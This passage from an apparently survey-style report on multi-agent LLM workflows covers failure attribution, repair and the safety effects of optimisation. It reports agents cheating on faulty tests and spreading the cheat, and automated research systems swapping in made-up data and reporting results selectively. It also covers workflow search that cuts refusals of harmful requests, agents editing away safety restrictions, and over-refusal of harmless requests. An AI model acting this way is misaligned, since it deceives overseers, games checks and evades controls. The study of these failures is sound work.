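With f at 5%, that is 94.25%, and only 55% of runs succeed, which is worse than having no check. The check breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 4%. ADP-MA's plan critic, which made the system worse at database queries, probably had a higher false-alarm rate than that.

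The 90% figure also assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the worker's. When the two run on the same model, as in MAS-ZERO, they can share a misunderstanding. If two-fifths of the worker's errors come from shared misunderstandings and the checker never catches them, the rate of uncaught errors per step is 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 2.6%, and 77% of runs succeed instead of 90%.

Related errors can help a chain by confining failures to fewer runs. If every error fell in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% would be free of errors. But in the bad runs the steps' outputs could all agree, leaving no inconsistency to reveal the errors.

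*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such cases in teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. In the other, agents criticised one another's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. These individual cases don't measure how strongly errors are related. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from Kim and colleagues don't measure this either, as they are estimates of extra work.

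### How multi-agent runs fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a classification of failures that many later studies use. They ran seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev and AG2, on tasks such as programming and maths. Expert annotators read 150 of the resulting traces closely and developed the categories from what they found. Once they had settled the definitions, they agreed well with one another (κ = 0.88). A model judge then applied the definitions to a larger collection of 1,642 traces. The 14 types of failure fall into three groups:

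| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against the stated reasoning |
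| Checking the work | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Common failures aren't always damaging. An agent that repeats a step may only waste money, while an incorrect check can let a wrong answer through. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking showed the largest difference. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so an incorrect check often does no harm, presumably because the work was right anyway.

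Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the frameworks. For AG2, they added a prompt section telling agents to verify their answer before presenting it, which raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 84.3% to 89.0%. Reorganising the agents into a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 88.8%. In ChatDev, better prompts raised the HumanEval score from 89.6% to 90.3%, and a new structure raised it to 91.5%. The new structure helped more on a set of complete programs, raising the score from 25.0% to 40.6%, but most of those programs still failed.

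The researchers chose these fixes after studying many failures by hand, whereas a meta-agent has to diagnose a single failure without help while the task is still running.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a workflow to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, called Who&When. The benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs, in which 127 multi-agent systems tried to answer questions that required web searches and files. Most of the logs (126) come from the kind of system that a meta-agent produces, in this case teams that an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled automatically for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

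In the benchmark, an action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps proceed correctly from there, would make the run succeed. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure.

Three experts applied this definition by judgement, without rerunning the systems. They spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

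Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are average accuracies over both kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original question:

| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
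| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure and another at finding the decisive step, where the best accuracy, 14.2%, was barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero. On the automatically assembled teams, the step-by-step method found 25.5% of the decisive steps when it was given the right answer to the task and 15.3% when it wasn't. The biologist wouldn't have the right answer to give it.

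### Better attribution in 2026

Newer methods trace how information moves through a run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first links each step to the earlier steps whose content it uses. A language model then marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements and follows their effects forwards and backwards. For each likely cause of the failure, it checks whether a correct action was possible at that point and whether that action would have made the run succeed.

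In one log, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. A web agent fetched a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the team answered five at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent left it out and used the eleventh film instead. DeFA attributed the error to step 16, as the human annotators had. The web agent had fetched the table correctly, and the answer at step 19 only repeated the mistake.

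With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%. Better models explain only part of this improvement, since GLM-5.2 found the step in 17.9% of logs when it read each log all at once and 31.5% when it searched by repeatedly halving the log.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement with GPT-4o, the model used in the original study. Its method also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. Without access to the right answers, it found the step responsible for the failure in 50.0% of logs from automatically assembled teams and 32.8% of those from Magentic-One. Three newer models did worse in the same system, finding about 40% of the steps for the automatically assembled teams, so the method may have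 been fitted to GPT-4o's behaviour.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes. It has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by planting an error in a successful run, and they kept only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore much more certain than if an expert had judged it afterwards. On 300 of the text-based runs, DeFA found the exact step where the error occurred 80.3% of the time. It found the responsible agent 85.4% of the time, counting only runs from multi-agent systems.

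But planted errors can leave traces unrelated to the mistake itself. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error because of how the benchmark's creators resumed the run. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the reasoning contains. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

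Models without this training lost at most 9 points, and DeFA does not train on the labels, so its score probably does not come from that shortcut. Planted errors do seem easier to find. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once, found 69.7% of the steps in the Who&When Pro runs and 17.9% in Who&When. Xu and Gao found a similar gap on another benchmark, where a simple classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. For a meta-agent facing its own failures, the Who&When figure of about one step in two is the better guide.

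Perfect accuracy may be impossible, because people also disagree about causes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled the critical step in failed runs. They agreed almost perfectly on runs that averaged 29 steps (κ = 0.91), but less well on coding runs that averaged 120 steps (κ = 0.67). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that a failure has one correct cause, and reports that language models do well when the scoring accepts several points of view. Accepting several causes is reasonable when a person wants to understand a failure, but a system that has to change one step still needs to choose among them.

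### Repairing the wrong step

If a system correctly identifies the step that caused a failure 53% of the time, and its repair of that step works 80% of the time, one attempt fixes about 42% of failed runs. At the 33% accuracy for Magentic-One, the same repair rate fixes about 26%. In most of the remaining cases, the system has changed a part of the workflow that did not cause the failure.

Blaming a step that is too late is worse than blaming one that is too early, provided the system reruns everything after the step it repairs. In the film example, a system that blamed step 12 would fetch the table again and rerun the comparison at step 16. A system that blamed step 19 would recount the films from the same faulty comparison and get five again, and the second count would seem to confirm the first. A meta-agent that is unsure which step failed should therefore go back further than its best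 guess, unless the earlier steps are expensive or impossible to repeat.

A repair can also seem to work when it only removes the symptom, as when MAS²'s rectifier deleted two review steps whose output had the wrong format. Or the run may simply have been lucky the second time. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs succeed by chance, so a fair test compares each repair with plain rerunning. One system it describes, DoVer, accepts a repair that succeeds in two out of three replays. If an unchanged workflow would succeed 40% of the time anyway, a useless repair passes this test with probability

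3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%.

*CausalFlow* (2026) reports turning 42.7% of failed runs into validated repairs. The same caution applies here, because it validates some of them by predicting the outcome instead of running the workflow again.

Attribution is more useful when a system combines many diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a program that turns lessons from many runs into written procedures. These diagnoses raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points more than the program's own diagnoses did. The role-level credit that Guo and colleagues use in training also accumulates over many runs. A meta-agent therefore has better grounds for revising its component library between tasks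 than for rewriting a workflow because of one diagnosis.

### An error or a discovery

Every log in these benchmarks comes from a run that the benchmark builders knew had failed, because they had the right answers. In research, a system first has to decide whether anything failed. If the biologist's workflow reports that a gene known for its role in the eye is highly active in diseased muscle, the cause may be swapped labels, contaminated samples or a real and important effect.

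A meta-agent that treats every surprising result as a fault will often be right, which makes the problem hard to detect. Suppose ten of 200 datasets contain something truly unexpected. The workflow finds all ten but also reports false surprises in 19 (10%) of the other 190, so it is right about 181 datasets, or 90.5%. If the meta-agent then reworks every surprising analysis until the result looks normal, it removes all 19 mistakes along with all ten discoveries. The system is now right about 190 datasets, or 95%, but can no longer discover anything unexpected.

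If the meta-agent reworks an unexpected result and overwrites the original, the biologist sees only an unremarkable gene list and has no reason to look further. An error that produces an expected result never triggers a repair, so the finished work will contain more errors that agree with existing beliefs than errors that contradict them.

Researchers could test how a meta-agent responds to unexpected results in a scientific workflow by giving it some datasets with scrambled labels and others with a real but surprising signal, then counting how many faults it fixed and how many signals survived. Without the real signals, the test could not detect a system that removes true results by "repairing" every anomaly. Who&When Pro has this limitation because it keeps a planted change only when the change makes a successful run fail.

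### Trying again until something is significant

The opposite habit is to treat an empty result as the fault and keep trying other methods. If a meta-agent tries up to five independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and stops at the first significant one, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Five analyses of the same muscle samples are not fully independent, since they share the samples' random variation. The true rate would usually be between 5% and 23%, depending on how much the methods differ.

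Repeated attempts can mislead a laboratory more than these rates suggest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are true, and a single analysis detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. One analysis per idea gives 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are wrong. Up to five independent attempts per idea give almost 100 true findings and about 204 false ones, so 67% are wrong.

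Testing each of the five attempts at the 1% level brings the overall false-positive rate back to 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. But the biologist can only make this correction if the system reports the attempts it abandoned.

### What automated research systems leave out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow basic scientific rules. They invented a task that could not have appeared in any training data. Each system had to develop a program that learned a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

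The researchers offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy ones, but in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly until the researchers added the best existing score for each dataset. The share of its chosen datasets that came from the easiest group then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

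To test for data leakage, where a program learns from the data reserved for its final test, the researchers made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. A program that hadn't learned from those labels should then score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test labels. However, four of the 20 programs from The AI Scientist v2 scored between 97% and 100%, because the system had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs. The final papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement, so a reader would have taken the scores as results on the original data.

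There was no sign that Agent Laboratory or the AI Scientist v2 picked whichever of two accuracy measures made its results look better, but their choices were still arbitrary. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and used a measure of its own.

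The clearest problem was selective reporting. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst, and swapped their test scores so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Test scores should not affect which version a system chooses. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-ranked version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory chose the best-ranked version 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% afterwards.

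Both systems date from 2025, and stronger models might avoid some of these mistakes, such as taking the first items on a list. But selective reporting arises because the part of each system that chooses between projects has access to the test scores, and a stronger model in the same position would still have that access.

The researchers also tried to detect such problems automatically. For each of the four problems, they collected 200 projects, half with the problem and half without, and added the problem by hand where natural examples were scarce. A language model that read only the finished paper was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the full logs and the code, it was right 74% of the time and caught 78% of the flawed projects.

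The audit also accused 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, auditing 1,000 projects would produce about 78 correct accusations and 270 false ones. An audit like this can help a person decide where to look, but it should not be the sole basis for rejecting work.

### Safeguards for surprising results

Recording the plan before anyone sees the results helps protect against reworking an analysis until it looks right. The plan can still allow for changes. For example, the biologist's plan could be to compare single genes, run one gene set analysis if none differs, and report both. Testing each at the 2.5% level keeps the overall false-positive rate just under 5%. The record has to be stored where the meta-agent cannot edit it, and any later change should be visible.

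A choice made early can still be arbitrary. Agent Laboratory fixed its accuracy measure during planning and kept to it, so the results could not influence the choice, but the choice depended on the order in which its instructions listed the measures. A plan also cannot list every possible surprise, and a meta-agent should be allowed to fix swapped labels even if nobody predicted them. A change should be judged by whether the reason for it would hold whatever the result had been. Swapped labels are an error even if the gene list looks perfect, but a result of "no genes found" is not itself a fault in the method.

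Keeping every abandoned branch makes it possible to check this distinction. The ordinary software that runs the workflow should keep the record, because an agent's own summary may leave out the same things as its final paper. The record should include each branch's code, data, result and reason for stopping. The improvement from 51% to 74% in detecting flawed projects is good evidence for keeping such records, and storage is cheap. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a complete log may support several explanations of a failure.

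The easiest response to a surprising result is to repeat the step unchanged before redesigning anything. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times with the same model and settings and measures how much the final outcome varies, but it validates this method only on artificial examples.

In the example of 200 datasets, repetition would help greatly if the 19 false surprises were random slips. If each slip had a 10% chance of recurring, about two would appear again in a repeat, and ten of the remaining 12 surprises would be real. But if the 19 came from a misunderstanding in the model, all of them would recur. Fixed code that gives the same output every time will also repeat its errors. Repeating an analysis cannot remove a coincidence in the data either, so the biologist needs new samples for that. A surprise that recurs should therefore be checked in a different way, such as by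 a separate agent that starts from the raw data or by the test with mixed groups of patients.

Some decisions should go to a person at points the designers fix in advance. Designers cannot rely on an agent to ask, since failing to ask for clarification is one of the 14 types of failure that Cemri and colleagues identified. According to Luo and colleagues, two other research systems, Carl and Zochi, require human experts to approve the work before experiments begin, before the write-up and after it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests placing human judgement in the agents' instructions, at the handoffs between them and in the criteria for accepting the final result. It also argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole. The comparison that wrongly treated 6,000 cells as independent supports this, because every table in that workflow met its contract.

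The Who&When annotators needed about 27 minutes per log even though they knew that each run had failed, so the biologist's limited time would be best spent at two points. One is before the comparison runs, when reading a one-page plan takes a few minutes and no result can influence the decision. The other is when a surprising result has appeared again in an unchanged repeat and the meta-agent proposes redesigning the analysis. The biologist should then see the original result beside the proposed change, and the system should keep both whatever the decision.

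## Whether optimising for task success weakens safety

A workflow can handle failures and surprises well and still do something unsafe. Most searches score a design on how many tasks it gets right, R, and some subtract a penalty for cost, giving a score of R − λC. Suppose the biologist's workflow has a step that strips names and birth dates before any data leave the hospital. The step costs c per run and does not change the gene list. Deleting it leaves R the same and raises the score by λc, so a search that tries the deletion will keep the change. The same applies to a step that asks permission before overwriting a file.

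Optimising for task success can also make a system less likely to refuse requests it should turn down, because the usual maths, coding and question-answering benchmarks contain almost no such requests. A refusal therefore counts as a wrong answer, and a search on these benchmarks favours designs that answer any request.

### An AFlow search that cut refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this with AFlow, which repeatedly edits a workflow and records what scored well. They ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval coding problems with the model Qwen2.5-72B, starting from a workflow that simply asks the model for an answer. They then gave the original workflow and the best new one 160 requests for malicious software. GPT-4o judged how harmful each reply was.

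| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 36.3% (58) | 5.6% (9) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% (87) | 83.1% (133) |

The winning workflow looks harmless. It makes three independent attempts at a task, and an "ensemble" step picks one of them. On a coding problem, this gives the model three chances to write a correct program.

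On a harmful request, the workflow gives the model three chances to comply. If the attempts were fully independent and the ensemble step always chose a program over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. That is close to the 5.6% observed, but the match may be partly luck, because Shao and colleagues ran the model at a setting that makes its replies vary little. A model that refused once would usually refuse again. AFlow's changes to the prompts may explain some of the drop.

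The ensemble step also made the harmful replies worse. In one case, it chose a program with working malicious functions over a mock-up that only printed messages. Shao and colleagues think it favours more detailed solutions, which is reasonable for ordinary code.

They then added a line telling the ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Refusals rose to 13.1% and harmful output fell to 77.5%, so the workflow regained 12 of the 49 refusals it had lost. They call this a patch because somebody has to find the dangerous step before writing the warning, and nobody can predict which steps the next search will produce. The warning also covers only the kinds of harm its writer had in mind.

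### Does this happen in general?

The drop in refusals is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one search with one optimiser, one older model and one safety benchmark. The model was also weak at refusing before the search began, when it fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that AFlow's final workflows were also simple ensembles on two other benchmarks, one of them run with GPT-5. It is an open question whether such ensembles would weaken refusals in a model that refuses more firmly.

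Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, found no such decline. They evolved workflows for task scores alone over 20 generations and then tested them on harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the executor. The three hand-made starting designs gave safe replies 18% to 56% of the time, and the evolved designs did so 39% to 58% of the time. Designs from the original Meta Agent Search, which also did not optimise for safety, gave safe replies more often, at 57% to 76%. Some of these safe replies may have come from designs that were simply unhelpful. The comparison did not measure helpfulness, and in other runs Rosser and Foerster found designs that answered anything outside their subject with an apology.

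Fixed workflows also have mixed effects on safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran more than 60,000 tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal on six leading models. On average, a multi-agent workflow scored within 2 points of the plain model. A workflow that splits a question into parts and merges the answers scored 7.3 points lower than the plain model, largely because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options before the question reached the agents. On the flattery test, this workflow lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Nobody had optimised these workflows, so the study doesn't test the effect of optimisation, but it shows that a safety result for one model and workflow can reverse for another.

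This problem also occurs with newer models. In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), personal-assistant agents running on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna revised their own instructions, memory or tools after ordinary tasks. The revised agents completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but in every comparison they failed some safety tests that unrevised copies passed. Das and colleagues kept only tests that the unrevised agent passed, and then reworded tasks to look for failures, so their results show that harmless work can lead to unsafe revisions but not how often it does.

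On this evidence, a search that ignores safety can badly weaken it but sometimes leaves it unchanged, and the task score does not show which has happened.

### Unsafe components from outside

A meta-agent that assembles existing components has a further problem, because it runs code that strangers wrote. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects to create 371 test cases, then asked six models to turn each project into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused most often, 7.3% of the time, and GPT-4o refused once.

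The models mostly treated the code as safe. When Shao and colleagues told them to assess each project and reject it if it looked unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. That is a large gain from one instruction, but Qwen3-235B would still have accepted about 115 of the 371 projects, and models with weaker coding skills improved less. Because every project in the set was malicious, these figures don't measure how many harmless projects the instruction would lead models to reject.

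A component library raises the same risk. AgentCo-op runs each outside program's own tests, which check that the program does its job but not whether it also does something else. Containers limit the damage the program can do to the rest of the computer, but they do not protect the patient data that the workflow gives it.

Components can also be unsafe without malice. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it worked as specified but left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning every tool before it enters the library and checking it again when a workflow uses it in a new setting, but they did not test this.

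### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents share work for reuse, they can pass on bad work as well as good. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, meaning that the design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in writing before it started. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy that test. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault, but making the faulty test pass was cheating.

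When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Those groups might have differed in other ways, such as how easy it was to cheat on their problems. But when Vaid planted records and controlled what each agent saw, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% with the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1.

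Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the code shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Contagion does not explain the whole gap, since some agents cheated before any neighbour had. Three rounds after the first wave, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% were cheating when honest agents posted warnings. In the team experiments, a warning worked much better before the system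 had accepted the cheat than afterwards.

These results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less controlled case, in which no one had planted a cheat. One of the agents working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

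### What this means for reusing past workflows

Vaid's agents wrote code, not workflows, so applying the result to a meta-agent is an inference. AFlow, Mimosa and SWIFT all give the designer earlier workflows that scored well. A high score resembles an "accepted" label, and if one of those workflows earned it by exploiting a fault in the scoring, the designer may copy the exploit.

The danger is probably greatest when the new task has the same faulty check as the old one. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent received only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a small difference. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. A library that stores short general rules, as SWIFT does, may therefore carry less risk than one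 that stores whole workflows with their scores.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For a workflow library, that would mean storing each workflow only after rescoring it on questions the search never used. Deleting rejected workflows also seems sensible, although Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

Workflows learned from harmless tasks can also make agents less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Agent Workflow Memory, which saves procedures from past tasks, in this case all harmless, and retrieves them for new ones. With these procedures, the share of harmful web requests that agents carried out in one test set rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

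In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved material with extra instructions of the same length, and most of the increase disappeared. The cause therefore seems to be the material's content rather than the longer prompt. Saved procedures show an agent how to finish a task but never when to decline one. The examples also helped agents format actions that had previously failed, which accounts for some of the increase. Adding records of past refusals reduced the harm, but agents then refused harmless requests as well.

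A stored workflow can also become unsafe when its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models make permission-checking programs more efficient. One way to do this is to remember that an action was allowed and check again only if something local changes. The programs passed every test, but the researchers then introduced a rule under which permission could lapse because of changes elsewhere. In the biologist's case, a patient might withdraw consent at another hospital while the workflow still relied on the earlier permission.

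The system ranked its stored programs by their old scores, and in 22 of 48 runs it kept choosing an unsafe program when the archive also held a correct one. After the archive was rescored under the new rule, all 48 runs were correct on the original tests. On new combinations of events, 43 were fully correct and three were still unsafe. In a separate experiment, programs that had to pass every current test were fully correct at the end and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing.

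### Adding safety to the score

Rosser and Foerster also ran searches that scored designs on both task success and safety. Their system groups similar designs and keeps those in each group that no other design beats on both measures, rather than combining the scores into one number. The designs it keeps become the parents of the next generation. The table gives each task score with the safety score in brackets. The highest safety score among the starting designs was 40.8.

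| Benchmark | Best task score at the start | Most accurate evolved design | Evolved design chosen for overall balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 78.0 | 79.0 (46.4) | 62.0 (86.0) |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 81.6 | 85.2 (54.0) | 84.0 (84.4) |
| GPQA (science) | 32.4 | 39.2 (52.0) | 36.8 (49.2) |

Safety rose by an average of 79.4%, from 40.8 to about 73. Task performance stayed level or improved on MMLU and GPQA. Rosser and Foerster say this of task performance in general, but the balanced DROP design scored 16 points below the best starting design. The MMLU design kept its accuracy but scored 76.0 on a separate helpfulness test, on which the starting designs all scored above 85.

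A design can also get a high safety score by refusing nearly everything. One GPQA design scored 95.2 for safety this way, but only 49.6 for helpfulness. Any search that rewards refusals therefore needs to include harmless requests in its tests.

How the search combines accuracy and refusal scores also matters. AFlow's winning workflow gained 11.7 points of accuracy, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 30.6 points. If the search had added the two scores with a weight on refusals, it would still have ranked that workflow above the original at any weight below about 0.38 (11.7/30.6). A minimum standard, such as "refuse at least as often as the original workflow", would have ruled it out regardless of accuracy. But with 160 harmful requests, a refusal rate near 36% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the winner needs a second test on new requests.

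Another option is to let a person choose the trade-off. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps a range of workflows with different strengths, so that a user can pick one without searching again. Its stated objectives include accuracy, cost and robustness but not safety, which would be a natural addition.

Scoring only the final answer can miss harm done in earlier steps. The biologist's workflow, for example, could return a harmless gene list after entering a patient's name into a public search engine. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains web-search agents and rewards them for safe queries as well as safe answers.

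Some protections should not depend on the score. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit its own control code may remove the safety restrictions in it. The system's safeguards are therefore in parts the agent cannot change, including the sandbox and the check on which files it may edit. In the biologist's case, the hospital's network could block patient data from leaving, whichever workflow the search selects.

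The system also needs a rule for when every candidate fails its safety tests. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements were unsafe. Keeping the current program whenever the replacements were rejected left an unsafe program running in all 14. Going back to the original program restored safety every time. If no earlier version passes the current tests either, the workflow should stop until a version passes.

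## What orchestrated AI systems have achieved in real research

Teams of AI agents have suggested drugs that act against leukaemia cells, handled most of a psychology study with 288 participants, and done much of the work behind a peer-reviewed conference paper. In nearly every case, people had designed the workflow beforehand. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents can do within a given workflow than of whether a meta-agent can choose a good one.

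### How much of the workflow each system chose

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A Supervisor agent allocates computing time among six kinds of agent, which generate hypotheses, review them, rank them through staged debates, group similar ones, improve the top-ranked ones, and summarise recurring criticisms for the other agents. The Supervisor chooses which agent works next, partly by tracking which methods have produced good hypotheses. The developers chose the six kinds, so in Akhbari's terms this is routing rather than meta-control. *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* also describes Co-Scientist as a set of prompted agents joined by explicit control logic, and adds that separate roles make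 failures easier to isolate.

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also follows stages that its developers laid out. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous workflow from hypotheses and experimental strategy to data analysis and follow-up ideas.

The meta-agent in *PeroMAS* manages a fixed team of agents but revises their instructions after each round. One agent reports which targets the latest solar-cell materials missed and why. The meta-agent checks this report against its record of past failures and then writes a new search strategy.

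*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the company Sakana AI for research that needs only a computer. The system follows a fixed sequence of phases, in which it investigates, gathers further evidence on the best result, and then writes the paper. A controller hands out research cycles to several workers in parallel. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric (a list of conditions that the work must meet), and a second agent then writes and tests the code. Within the fixed phases, the agents have a lot of freedom over the research, including which comparisons to run at the end.

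The system used for psychology research in *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) has the most control over its own structure. A master agent coordinates agents for nine jobs, from forming an idea to assembling the final document. Some of these agents can create further agents when they need help, change their plan when a check fails, and stop when the work passes or they reach a limit. For example, the agent for figures creates a separate agent for each panel. More than 50 agents contributed at various stages. People therefore designed the top level of the workflow, and the system designed much of the structure below it.

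Even here, the response to a surprising result follows a decision tree that people wrote. Evidence that contradicts the hypothesis leads to a new theory, and an imprecise result leads to a more precise study. Yue and colleagues would count this as a static branch.

Mimosa and AgentCo-op do compose their own workflows, but Mimosa's results come from a benchmark, and AgentCo-op's genomics cases still need confirmation by other methods.

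### What laboratories confirmed

Co-Scientist's most detailed test was to find new uses for approved drugs in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions for laboratory testing, and three of the five acted against leukaemia cells. In a second test, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and experts again chose which to try. A third test, on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), used miniature livers grown from human cells.

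| What Co-Scientist proposed | Tested | Worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Types of drug for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

Three successes out of five are too few to give a useful success rate, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The experts' selection also makes it hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed. To measure that, a study would have to test drugs that the same oncologists had picked without its list.

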